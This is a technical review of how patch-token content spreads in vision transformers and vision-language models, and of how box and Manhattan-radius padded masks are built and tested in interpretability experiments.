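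The content could get there through the class token. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, from November 2026, traces this route through DINOv2-L's 24 layers, using 100 photographs with the objects outlined. The tokens that later became register-like began to attend heavily to the class token at around layer 13, and by layer 15, 40% of their attention went to it. Their vectors began to lengthen sharply at about layer 17. The class token began to concentrate its attention on them only at layers 18 to 20.

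Order alone doesn't prove cause, so the researchers limited how much attention any patch token could give the class token and spread the rest across the patches. The table shows average vector lengths and the share of the class token's attention that went to register-like tokens.

| Largest weight allowed | Vector length, register-like | Vector length, other background | Share of class token's attention |
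|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 54 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 14% |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 12% |

Blocking the route completely shortened the register-like tokens' vectors by 76%. The steady response is good evidence that reading from the class token is an upstream cause of these tokens. It isn't the only cause, because their vectors were still more than twice as long as those of other background tokens. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues found are consistent with the same account, in which patch tokens first read global information and the MLPs then amplify it.

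Distance on the grid hardly matters on this route. The class token can take in information from the dog's nose in one layer, and a token in the far corner can get it from the class token in the next, without involving any of the tokens in between. As supporting evidence, *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that self-attention markedly increases the similarity between the class token and the patch tokens.

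Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, argues that register-like tokens are a symptom of a broader phenomenon called semantic diffusion, in which global information spreads through patch tokens beyond what their own part of the image justifies. Su attributes this to training that rewards models for recognising whole images. One sign of it is that the patch most similar to the class token is usually on the object in shallow layers, but less often in deeper ones.

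To address this, Su replaced softmax, which gives every token at least a small weight, with entmax, which can give a weight of exactly zero. A token could still draw on any other but no longer had to draw on all of them. With this change, a small model called DINO improved from 42.80 to 48.78 on one benchmark for labelling each part of an image, and by one or two points on two others. Its accuracy at classifying whole images rose from 69.50% to 70.06%.

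The gain suggests that some of the ordinary mixing was harmful. This is indirect evidence of spread, because Su did not trace content from one patch to another, and it comes from a single small model. Some global information can also be useful in a patch token. The shallow layers kept their class information on the object but were much worse at labelling its parts.

### Evidence that tokens keep their own patch

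Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, found that it is easy to tell which token came from which patch in a standard vision transformer. This should be hard if content spread freely. They trained networks to reconstruct the image from the model's tokens, then replaced a random 20% of the tokens with the same random noise and examined the reconstructions.

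Noise added after the encoder appeared only in the patches of the altered tokens, but that might just show that the reconstruction works patch by patch. Adding noise before the encoder was a stronger test, because every layer of self-attention could have spread it. That noise also stayed in the patches where it was added.

The same test gave a very different result on DETR, a transformer that detects objects. The reconstruction replaced the noisy tokens with plausible content that blended into the picture. DETR's convolutional network mixes neighbouring pixels before the transformer receives any tokens, and the reverse network could mix them again, so the researchers repeated the test with a reverse network that rebuilt each patch from only one token. Noise added before the encoder was still nearly impossible to pick out afterwards, so DETR's encoder was also spreading content.

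They also switched off attention between patch tokens in the vision transformer, so that only the class token could take information from them, and fine-tuned the model again. It then classified about 69% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84% for the ordinary model on near-perfect reconstructions of the photographs. Exchange between patches therefore added roughly 15 percentage points, though the model can apparently classify most of the photographs without it.

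This is good evidence that a token keeps its own patch's content, but weaker evidence that other tokens have no copy. Attention adds content to a token without removing it from the source, so a token can keep its content while other tokens hold copies. The reverse networks were also trained to minimise average pixel error. A faint trace of the dog's class or the nose's colour in a wall token would barely affect that error, even if a probe or a language model could detect the trace.

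Testing with noise may also make information seem to spread less than it does. In the face study, noise in the nose patch affected the person's identity far less than a realistic nose that changed the patch's vector by the same amount. A model may pass on meaningful features but respond little to meaningless ones.

### What this means for a local mask

A researcher who wants to remove the dog's nose has some reason to mask the surrounding tokens too. Attention between nearby tokens matters most for preserving performance, and in the face study the evidence for a changed nose was mostly in other tokens. But no single mask width will suit every model. Training with CutMix can produce heads that attend to little beyond their own token, an MAE can attend across the whole image from its first layer, and DETR mixes content across positions, whereas a standard vision transformer keeps it in place.

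Any local mask will miss some of the content. A register-like token in a corner of the wall may hold information about the dog, and a mask around the dog's nose would not remove it. The patch tokens that reach LLaVA 1.5's language model may also already contain information from the class token.

How much this matters probably depends on the question. The studies that found distant content tested for image class or object identity, not for details such as the colour of a nose in the background. A local mask is therefore more likely to remove the answer "pink" than the answer "dog".

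## Why can a patch's evidence survive when its token is masked?

When LLaVA 1.5 still answers "dog" with the nose token masked, the ears and eyes are enough to explain the answer. They can't explain the answer "pink", because only the masked patch showed that colour. Masking a single token can therefore fail for different reasons, which need different remedies.

In the "dog" case, other patches show the same animal. This redundancy needs no attention between tokens, because a model that processed every patch separately could still detect a dog from the ears. In the "pink" case, another token must have received the nose's colour before the researcher applied the mask. This is an outward leak. A third possibility is refill, where the mask empties the token but later layers write evidence from other tokens into it. That evidence may be a copy of what the token lost, or separate evidence about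 the same dog from a neighbouring patch.

Refill resembles self-repair, which *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes as later components partly restoring a model's output after an earlier one is ablated. But refill concerns the content of one token rather than the model's output, and either can happen without the other.

### How the timing of the mask matters

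| Mask | Redundancy | Outward leak | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pixels before the encoder runs | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Drop the token before the first attention layer | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Replace the vector at the input and again after every layer | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Replace the vector once, midway through the encoder | Possible | Possible | Possible |
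| Replace the vector once, after LLaVA 1.5's projector | Possible | Possible | Only from earlier tokens |

If a researcher paints the nose grey, no token can copy its colour, but each layer can still add content from the rest of the dog to the grey patch's token. Dropping the token prevents this because there is no longer a token to add content to. A mask applied after the projector doesn't remove what the encoder has already copied from the nose into other tokens. LLaVA's causal language model can then add content back to the masked nose token, at position 348, from the patch tokens above it and to its left, but not from those below.

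Refill matters most when the result depends only on the masked position. If the language model can attend to the cheek token directly, having the cheek's information in the nose token as well adds little. But a classifier that scores the nose from the nose token alone will attribute to the nose anything that other tokens have written there.

Asking the same question with two different masks can separate some of these causes. If the model stops answering "pink" when the patch's pixels are greyed out, but still answers "pink" when the token is masked after the projector, the encoder probably copied the colour into other tokens. If the model still answers "dog" when the nose token never enters the encoder, the evidence is in other patches or the model is guessing from the scene.

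*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) checks for that kind of guessing by removing exactly one object from each photograph and filling the hole with plausible background. If the model still detects the missing object, it is relying on context, and masking the object's tokens in the original photograph would be a poor test of what those tokens contribute.

### Copies that outlast the original

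Huang and Chang's counting experiments include a clear example of information spreading from an object's tokens to others. One of their pictures showed a square filling one patch and a rectangle filling three, on a blank background. They overwrote the rectangle's tokens with blank tokens from a picture without the rectangle. This lowered the model's count from 2 to 1 when done in the early layers, but the count stayed at 2 when it was done in later layers. No other patch showed the rectangle, so other tokens must already have held information about it.

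In *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, Kumar and Jain (2026) looked for signs of objects in the background tokens around them. They ran 900 photographs through four versions of DINOv2, both whole and cropped along patch boundaries, which kept the pixels inside each remaining patch identical. They then measured how much each token's vector changed direction between the two runs. In the layer with the largest contrast, background tokens 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed direction 32% to 67% more than those at least 64 pixels away.

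Much of that difference came from position, because objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph. When Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same place in the image, at an intermediate layer, the difference vanished in the two ordinary models. It was 8% and 20% in the two models with register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch and where a model can store global information. Nearly all of this difference was within 16 pixels of the object, or roughly one patch, and it shrank in layers closer to the output.

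Even this may overstate the leak, since a patch close to an object can contain a small part of it. Cropping also changes more than the object's visibility. The study is decent evidence that some models pass object content to adjacent background patches, but not that all of them do.

Information seems to leak much more between parts of the same object. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict attributes of birds and faces, such as the colour of a bird's wing, from the tokens of one part. They subtracted the probes' score on the wrong parts from their score on the right part. A difference near zero means that a bird's head, for example, predicts the wing's attributes about as well as the wing does.

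A small difference could still come from redundancy between parts, because birds with dark heads often have dark wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of mask. Late masking selects a part's tokens after the encoder has processed the whole image. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer, so any remaining similarity must come from real correlations between the parts.

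| Encoder | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

For birds, the difference is small even with early masking, so redundancy explains much of the overlap. Faces are a clearer test because their attributes are less redundant. For example, a smile is a poor guide to whether someone is wearing a hat. Early masking gives a difference of about 0.25 for faces, and late masking removes most of it. Some of that drop may come from the probes, since early masking used a class token for each part and late masking used an average of patch tokens, but the drop seems too large for that to be the main reason.

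The same problem appears in chest X-rays. For RAD-DINO, an encoder built for X-rays, the region that best predicted a medical finding under late masking overlapped the area radiologists had outlined in 53% of cases, averaged over ten findings. Early masking raised this to 62%.

In a vision-language model, a patch's information can also be copied into text tokens. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs until seven models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly before. They then restored the vectors from the clean photographs at every image position, one layer at a time. This repaired 92–100% of the answers in the first layer they tested, but at most 2% in the last. Restoring the text tokens after the image instead repaired 1–3% in the first layer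 and 99–100% in the last.

In LLaVA 1.5, the effect of restoring the image tokens had fallen by half at about layer 10 of the language model's 32 layers. By then, the text tokens already contained the evidence needed for the answer. A linear probe could still recover the relevant information from the image tokens at later layers, but changing those tokens no longer changed the answer.

The experiment also covers the reverse intervention, because a degraded run with clean text tokens is in exactly the same state as a clean run with degraded image tokens. The two curves therefore show when damage to the whole image stops affecting the answer. In LLaVA 1.5, this happens for about half the answers by layer 8.7. Between layers 8.7 and 10.0, either the image tokens or the text tokens were usually enough by themselves. In Gemma 4, this range was wider, from layer 22.0 to 26.4 of 48. Masking every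 image token after that point could still leave the evidence in the text tokens.

### How quickly a token can refill

The weights from the earlier toy example show how refill works. In each layer, a token takes 1/4 of its new signal from itself, 1/8 from each side neighbour and 1/16 from each diagonal neighbour. Suppose an object fills a 3 by 3 block, all nine tokens have a signal of 1, and a researcher zeroes the centre once. After one layer, the centre holds

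4 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/16 = 12/16

Without the mask it would have held 1, so a single layer has restored 75% of its signal.

Suppose the object fills 5 by 5 tokens and she zeroes the inner 3 by 3. The centre's immediate neighbours are empty too, so the centre is still empty after one layer. Signal from the outer ring takes two layers to reach it. In the two-layer table, the inner nine weights add up to 36 + 4 × 24 + 4 × 16 = 196 out of 256. The other 60 are for the ring, so the centre recovers to 60/256, or 23%. If she had zeroed only the centre, it would have recovered to 220/256, or 86%.

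In these examples, the centre fills up with its neighbours' evidence, but it can also regain its own. In the original case, a single token starts with all the signal. If we zero that token after the first layer, its eight neighbours already hold 3/4 of the signal between them, and they send some of it back in the second layer. The centre then holds 20/256, compared with 36/256 without masking. The content can return only because it spread to the neighbours before the token was masked.

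A trained model may not refill a token this readily, since its heads might ignore the neighbours or copy features irrelevant to the question. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, tested refill directly in small three-layer transformers. The models learned to fill in hidden cells on a board of symbols, where each object was a particular arrangement of symbols. For a hidden cell in object A, the researchers edited the part of its vector that identified the object so that it indicated object B. If the edit worked, the model would fill in B's symbol for that cell.

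When no attention layer followed the edit, editing every token in the object worked no better than editing this one token. At earlier stages, editing every token worked significantly better, which fits the idea that the unedited tokens had been overwriting the single-token change. The model's prediction for a cell depends only on that cell's final vector, so neighbouring tokens could affect the prediction only by changing that vector.

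Ferry and colleagues call this self-healing. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because editing the whole object both removes the evidence for A and gives the neighbours evidence for B, which they can pass to the hidden cell.

### An audit of part-based classifiers

Refill causes trouble for classifiers that explain a decision by crediting parts of the image. Such a classifier might identify a bird and report that most of the evidence came from its head. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) describes an audit that tests whether the evidence comes from the credited part.

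Let eₙ(x) be the evidence a classifier credits to part n of image x. The audit makes two altered images for each part: xₙ, in which every other part's pixels are gone, and x₋ₙ, in which only part n's pixels are gone. It then calculates:

cross-part conflation = Σₙ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σₙ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

Conflation measures how much a part's credit changes when the other parts are removed, while retained evidence measures how much credit remains when the part itself is removed. If a classifier assigns 10 units of evidence to a bird's head and still assigns it 8 after the head is greyed out, the head has retained 80% of its evidence. Both measures would be zero if each part's credit came only from its own pixels and the replacement pixels produced no evidence.

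Tomczyk and colleagues ran the audit on 200 bird photographs, replacing pixels with the mean colour, a blur or noise. The table gives the mean-colour results for five existing classifiers and two versions of the researchers' own model, one with ordinary attention and one that encodes each part separately from the rest of the image.

| Classifier | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|
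| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| Researchers' model, full attention | 20.4% | 86.0% |
| Researchers' model, isolated parts | 0.0% | 5.9% |

Existing models retain an average of 66% to 86% of the evidence across the 200 photographs. These averages are better figures to use than the slightly higher range of 75–95% shown in an illustration in the paper.

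The retained evidence comes mostly from the rest of the bird. The tokens at the head's position take in that evidence, and the classifier attributes it to the head. Other tokens can't have copied the head's own content, because its pixels were removed before the encoder ran.

ProtoViT has low conflation but high retained evidence. Its parts together cover only 16% of the image, so removing the other parts leaves most of the image intact, and the tokens can still use information from it. ProtoPNet's parts cover the entire image, so the same test removes far more. Low conflation alone is therefore weak evidence that a part's credit is local.

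### Leaked context or a response to grey?

Some retained evidence could be a response to the replacement. For example, the token for a grey patch might resemble a grey bird's wing. The measure also uses absolute values, so it counts any evidence the altered part produces, even if it has the opposite sign. With a blur, PDiscoFormer's retained evidence was 108%, which can't be a share of the original evidence.

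Comparing two versions of the researchers' own model gives a rough estimate of how much the replacement colour and context each contribute. Both versions use the same parts and training losses, but only one lets tokens attend outside their part. The isolated version, which can respond only to the replacement pixels, retained 5.9%, while the version with full attention retained 86.0%. If both respond to grey in about the same way, the colour accounts for about 6 percentage points and context for the other 80.

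The result depends on the replacement. With noise, the isolated version retained 6.2% and the other version 81.1%. With a blur, they retained 18.8% and 94.7%, presumably because a blur preserves colours that help identify a bird. On STL-10, a set of small images, the isolated version retained 51% after a blur. The mean colour and noise are better choices for this test.

The subtraction isn't exact, because the researchers trained the two versions separately. Full attention also lets the model compare a grey region with its surroundings, which it can't do when the parts are isolated. When the researchers greyed out every part at once, the full-attention version still identified the right species in 37.5% of photographs, against 0.7% for the isolated version and 0.5% for guessing. It may have used the bird's outline or the background. Some of the 80 points could come from similar cues.

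The researchers also ran a swap test without grey patches, replacing one part of a bird with the same part from the species the model had ranked second. With full attention, the swapped part still favoured the original species in 86% of 1,040 swaps and favoured the new one in only 11%. With isolated parts, the figures were 3% and 65%. A real wing from another bird supplies plenty of evidence of its own, but with full attention the context usually overrode it. The replacement colour is therefore unlikely to explain the audit's main result.

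Tomczyk and colleagues also isolated the parts of the other five classifiers, but they report only the accuracy of those versions, not how much evidence they retain, so the same subtraction isn't possible. Without this isolation, four of the five retain about as much evidence as the full-attention model, and context is probably the main cause there too.

### An edit that fades between layers

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, reports an effect that resembles refill but is harder to interpret. Sanghavi took a 12-layer vision transformer trained only to classify images and, at each layer, trained a linear probe to predict the distance to the surface shown in each patch. The probe's weights define one direction in the token's vector space, and the token's position along that direction gives the predicted depth.

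Sanghavi then chose 20 pairs of indoor photographs with very different depths. In each pair, Sanghavi replaced the depth component of the first image's vectors at one layer with that of the second, leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged. Probes at later layers measured how much of the change remained.

| Edited layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
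| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% |

Sanghavi concludes that the model partly recomputes depth at each layer instead of only carrying it forward. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that neighbours refill a masked token. The formula for the edit doesn't specify a subset of tokens, so the edit apparently applies to all the patch tokens at once. If so, no neighbouring patch kept its original value along the edited direction. The model could have recovered the depth information from the other 767 dimensions of the same token or of other tokens.

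Each layer also has its own probe, with its own direction. If the direction for depth differs sharply between layers 1 and 2, the second probe will miss most of an edit made along the first direction, even if the edit is still there. The 12% figure may partly reflect that mismatch. The result does support caution about narrow edits. Removing one feature from a token is much weaker than replacing the whole vector, because the model may be able to reconstruct the feature from what remains.

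### When one token is enough

Huang and Chang's study also contains the best counterexample. Swapping the square's token in the middle layers, as described earlier, raised the count from 1 to 2. In the reverse swap, a square's token from the one-object picture lowered the count in the two-object picture to 1, even though all three of the rectangle's tokens were still in place. Neither those tokens nor the later layers restored the count to 2.

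One reason may be that swapping in a vector from another picture supplies a different count, which conflicts with the right one. An average vector only lacks the count, so the model can still use other tokens. The pictures were also unusually simple, so very few tokens held any evidence about objects.

The effect weakened as the number of objects grew. In one test, the source picture had a rectangle and two squares, and the target had only the rectangle. Moving the rectangle's tokens from the source to the target raised the answer from 1 to 2 at some middle layers, but never to 3. Also moving the tokens of one square didn't help. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, all with one fine-tuned model.

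For questions about photographs, the evidence usually seems to occupy more than one token, but not many. Bhutani and colleagues ranked the tokens in the vision encoder by how strongly each clean vector would push the model towards its original answer. In LLaVA 1.5, restoring about the top 15 of 576 tokens recovered half as many answers as restoring them all. Restoring tokens in random order took about 127 to reach the same level. Across four models with vision encoders, the number needed in ranked order was between 12 and 23.

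After the projector, only about four clean tokens were enough to repair an answer in InternVL3.5 and Qwen2-VL, but each of those tokens combines four patches. LLaVA 1.5 doesn't merge patches and still needed 11. Removing the same tokens from a clean image might not destroy the answer, since other tokens could hold copies of the same information.

Masking a single token is most reliable when only one patch shows the evidence and the mask is applied before any attention. The pink nose meets the first condition, so greying out its patch at the input should be enough. Attention may still bring information about fur and ears into that token, but no other patch can supply the colour. Later in the network, masking one token can be enough if the output depends on that token alone and no attention layer follows, as in the last stage of Ferry and colleagues' model. Masking the nose token after LLaVA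 1.5's projector meets neither of these later conditions, because the encoder could have copied the colour to other tokens over more than twenty layers, and the language model can attend to all of those tokens.

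## How are box and Manhattan-radius masks built?

If the encoder has copied the nose's colour into nearby tokens, a researcher can try masking those tokens too. A padded mask covers the target token and every token within distance r of it on the grid. The mask's shape depends on how she measures distance.

### Squares and diamonds

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the row and column of the target token i. A box mask of radius r covers every token j for which

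max(|aⱼ − aᵢ|, |bⱼ − bᵢ|) ≤ r

A Manhattan mask of radius r covers every token for which

|aⱼ − aᵢ| + |bⱼ − bᵢ| ≤ r

The box is a square with 2r + 1 tokens on each side, so it contains (2r + 1)² tokens. (Mathematicians call its distance the Chebyshev distance.) The Manhattan mask is a diamond. Its middle row has 2r + 1 tokens and each row further up or down has two fewer, which adds up to 2r² + 2r + 1. These are the counts for a target far from the edge of the grid:

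| r | Tokens in box | Tokens in Manhattan mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 |
| 3 | 49 | 25 |

For the nose token at row 14, column 12, a box of radius 1 covers rows 13 to 15 and columns 11 to 13. In LLaVA 1.5's sequence, those are positions 323–325, 347–349 and 371–373. A Manhattan radius of 1 leaves out the four corners, so it covers only 324, 347–349 and 372.

A box mask treats a diagonal neighbour as distance 1, the same as the token directly to the right, while a Manhattan-radius mask treats it as distance 2, the same as a token two columns away. The straight-line distance between the patch centres is about 1.4 patches. Self-attention has no built-in rule about diagonals, so the better shape depends on where a particular model's heads have copied the content.

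### Coverage in the toy example

In the earlier toy example, two layers of mixing spread one token's signal over a square of 25 tokens. A mask applied after the second layer would cover these shares of the signal:

| Mask | Tokens | Signal covered |
|---|---|---|
| Target token only | 1 | 14% |
| Manhattan radius 1 | 5 | 52% |
| Box radius 1 | 9 | 77% |
| Manhattan radius 2 | 13 | 86% |
| Box radius 2 | 25 | 100% |

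Each mask in the table contains the one above it and adds the tokens with the most remaining signal, so the example doesn't favour either shape at these sizes. Adding tokens gives diminishing returns. Going from 1 token to 9 adds 63 percentage points, while the last 12 tokens add only 14. Even a small share of the signal may be enough for a model to answer "pink", though. A mask with a Manhattan radius of 3 also has 25 tokens but covers 98% of the signal, because it misses the corners of the square and includes four tokens that the signal hasn't reached.

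The box fits this toy example well because tokens receive signal directly from their diagonal neighbours. If they received it only from their four side neighbours, the signal would spread in a diamond, and a 13-token mask with a Manhattan radius of 2 would cover all of it after two layers.

### From an object to a mask

Many experiments mask a whole object, starting from its outline in pixels. The outline must go through the same cropping and resizing as the image, or it will land on the wrong tokens. Neo and colleagues describe LLaVA 1.5 as cropping the image to a square, while *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* describes it as padding the image to a square. Software versions may well differ on this step.

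In a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high, the point 510 pixels across and 410 down falls under the token at row 20, column 21 with a centred crop, but under the token at row 18, column 19 with equal padding above and below. A box of radius 1 around either token would miss the other.

The researcher then needs a rule for patches that the object only partly fills. *Mechanisms of Object Localization* and *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) both select every token whose patch overlaps the object by at least one pixel. This rule already adds a little padding. An object of 28 by 28 pixels fills exactly four of LLaVA's patches if it lines up with them, but touches nine if it moves one pixel down and one to the right. A rule that accepted only patches wholly inside the object would select four tokens in the first case and one in the second. The looser rule makes sense for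 removing an object, since even a few remaining pixels could be evidence of it.

Next, the researcher dilates the selection by adding every token within distance r of any selected token. The choice between box and Manhattan distance matters less here than for a single token. Around a dog's face that fills 5 by 5 tokens, a box radius of 1 gives 49 tokens and a Manhattan radius of 1 gives 45, because only the four corners differ.

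*Mechanisms of Object Localization* also shrinks masks by removing layers of tokens from the object's edge, so the masks range from covering only the object's core to including its surroundings. In LLaVA 1.5, the average mask covered 8% of the tokens at its original size, 3% with one layer removed, 1% with two layers removed, 14% with one layer of padding, and 21% with two layers of padding.

Descriptions of a mask's buffer can leave its shape unclear. Neo and colleagues' smaller buffer adds "immediately adjacent tokens" and their larger one adds tokens "up to 2 positions away". Either description could fit a box or a diamond. Their masks averaged 12.6 tokens without a buffer, 33.4 with the smaller one and 60 with the larger one.

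These counts are weak evidence that the padding is a box. Around a solid rectangle, the second layer of padding has eight more tokens than the first if the padding is a box, and four more if it is a diamond. The averages imply 5.8 more. Objects close to the edge of the picture would lower that figure, so they can't explain why it is above four. But real objects aren't rectangles, and one that appears in two separate pieces could raise the figure.

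At the edge of the grid, the mask leaves out any positions that fall outside the grid. In a corner, a box of radius 1 has four tokens and a Manhattan mask of the same radius has three. The calculation should use rows and columns instead of positions in the sequence, because adding one to a position at the end of a row can mask a token far from the target. For example, position 359 is the last token in row 14, but position 360 is the first token in row 15, on the opposite side of the image.

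### When a token covers four patches

InternVL3.5 and Qwen2-VL merge patches in 2 by 2 blocks, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, and one layer of padding extends twice as far in pixels as it does in LLaVA 1.5. The padding can also be uneven. If the target patch is in the top left of its block, a box radius of 1 on the merged grid extends two patches above and to the left of it, but three below and to the right.

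Merging also affects masks applied before the encoder. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) dropped an object's patches before Qwen2-VL's encoder ran. The model later merges patches in blocks of four, so they dropped the whole block whenever the object touched any part of it, which usually removed somewhat more than the object.

InternVL3.5 encodes a thumbnail of the whole picture as well as separate, more detailed tiles, and *Mechanisms of Object Localization* masks the object in both. One layer of padding raised the average share of masked tokens from 13% to 23% in the thumbnail, but only from 10% to 14% in the tiles, where each token covers less of the scene.

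The same radius can also mask different amounts of the picture in different models. In Liu and colleagues' photographs of household objects, one layer of padding (r = 1) raised the masked share from 4.9% to 9.5% in LLaVA 1.5, but only from 4.2% to 6.7% in Qwen2.5-VL, presumably because Qwen2.5-VL divided the photographs into a finer grid.

### Outlines and bounding boxes

A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle around an object. Padding it is different from dilating the object's outline by a box radius. For example, if a dog's leash runs diagonally across the picture, it might touch ten tokens, each in a different row and column. Dilating its outline by a box radius of 1 gives 54 tokens. Its bounding box contains 100 tokens, and padding that by 1 gives 144, most of which don't touch the leash.

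Rectangles suit lines of text better. *Vision Token Masking Alone Cannot Prevent PHI Leakage in Medical Document OCR* (Young, 2025) used them to try to hide personal details, such as names and account numbers, from a model that reads scanned documents. Young mapped the rectangle around each detail on a synthetic medical bill to a 40 by 40 grid, then expanded it by 1, 2 or 3 patches to allow for imprecise rectangles and for the area of the page that influences each token.

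Each bill had several details to mask, so the masks covered 33.7% of the grid at r = 1 and 65.0% at r = 3. For r = 2, the paper gives both 43.1% and 52.1%. Its description of the grid is also inconsistent, since 16-pixel patches would divide a 1,024-pixel image into 64 rows, not 40. The masks may not have lined up exactly with the text.

### Manhattan distance in other methods

*Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) uses a box mask around a single token to study redundant image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT. It replaces all nine tokens in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood and measures how much the model's output changes, then combines this with a test that replaces only the centre token. Each replaced token becomes the vector the language model uses for padding text. That vector may be unlike any image token, so it could change the output just because it is unfamiliar, as a vector of zeros could.

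None of the masking studies discussed here specifies a Manhattan radius r, so they offer no established way to choose it. For padded masks in general, they mostly compare results for a few small values. Young also tested a separate radius, from 1 to 8, for each type of personal detail.

Manhattan distance does appear in *MCA-LLaVA*, but for another purpose. Zhao and colleagues use it in the language model's position encoding. They count rows and columns inwards from the nearest corner of the image, so all four corner tokens have the coordinates (0, 0). Their formula for the distance between two tokens is

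(xⱼ − xᵢ) + (yⱼ − yᵢ)

This distance formula has no absolute values, so tokens at (0, 3) and (3, 0) in the same quarter of the image are at distance 0, although they are six steps apart on the grid. The method's "Manhattan causal mask" is a permanent part of the model's attention and doesn't remove a target token's content to test what that token contributes.

A box mask can also be built into a model. Zhang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection*, built a system that detects defects by reconstructing an image's features. They trained it only on normal images, so a poor reconstruction should indicate a defect. But a token can reconstruct a defect accurately by copying from its neighbours. To prevent this, they set the attention score to minus infinity for every pair of tokens within a box radius of (N − 1)/2,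 where N is the width of the box, including each token paired with itself.

Each token therefore can't attend to its own neighbourhood, but distant tokens still can. A padded mask around a dog's nose instead removes that region's content for every token. In tests on medical scans, the neighbourhood restriction raised the chance that an abnormal image scored higher than a normal one from 84.1% to 87.7%. It helps the system find defects, but it wouldn't show what any particular patch contributes.

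### Choosing neighbours by similarity

A mask doesn't have to use distance on the grid at all. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, choose a target's neighbours by how similar their vectors are. Before the language model's first layer, they calculate the cosine similarity s between the target and every other token. They then multiply the attention scores for each token, in every head and layer, by

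1 − 0.9s if s is at least 0.7, or 1 otherwise

The target's similarity to itself is 1, so it keeps 10% of its scores. A token with a similarity of 0.8 to the target keeps 28%, and one with a similarity of 0.6 is unaffected.

This is weaker than attention masking, because the suppressed tokens can still receive attention. If a token's score is negative, multiplying it by 0.1 moves it closer to zero, which increases the attention that token receives unless the other scores change too.

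Deiseroth and colleagues tested different settings on a random sample of photographs and chose the threshold of 0.7 and the factor of 0.9 because they produced maps of important tokens that best matched the outlines of the objects. Suppressing similar tokens together gave better maps than suppressing one at a time or masking the tokens completely.

That supports the idea that evidence about an object is spread over several tokens, but it doesn't show that the method catches copies of a patch's content. Tokens on the same object tend to be similar, so suppressing them as a group would give them similar importance and help fill in the outline even if the method caught no copies.

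Selecting tokens by similarity can find some that a small box would miss, such as one on the dog's other ear or on a second dog across the room. But it can also miss a token right beside the target. The information in a cheek token might be almost entirely about fur, and its similarity to the nose token well below 0.7, but it could still hold enough of the nose's colour for the model to answer "pink".

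## What have experiments with padded masks found?

Most experiments with padded masks cover a whole object instead of a single patch such as the dog's nose. Researchers mask the tokens under the object, add one or two rings of neighbouring tokens, and compare how often the model fails with and without the padding. Padding usually causes more failures, but the effect ranges from almost no change to more than twice as many.

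### Small objects in LLaVA 1.5

Neo and colleagues took their photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. They chose scenes with fewer than four labelled objects, one of which was small and the only one of its kind. They then covered that object's pixels with noise and kept the photograph only if the model recognised the object in the original but not in the noisy version. That left 4,318 photographs in which the model should not have been able to guess the object from its surroundings.

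The researchers mean-ablated tokens after the projector and ran three tests. In the first, the model described the picture, and the researchers checked whether the description named the object. In the second, the model answered yes or no to whether the object was in the picture. The third used open questions, such as what was on the bed, about 100 hand-picked pictures. The table gives the share of LLaVA 1.5's correct answers that became wrong after ablation.

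| Masked tokens | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one ring | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Highest gradients | 60 | 59% | 49% | 71% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 60 | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Register-like | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

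Masking random tokens did little damage, so the effect of padding doesn't come simply from masking more of the picture. The gradient rows are a harder comparison, because the masked tokens there are the ones ranked most important for the answer "yes" by integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients over many small steps towards the real input. Masking the object and one ring (33 tokens) still did more damage than masking the top 40 tokens on that ranking.

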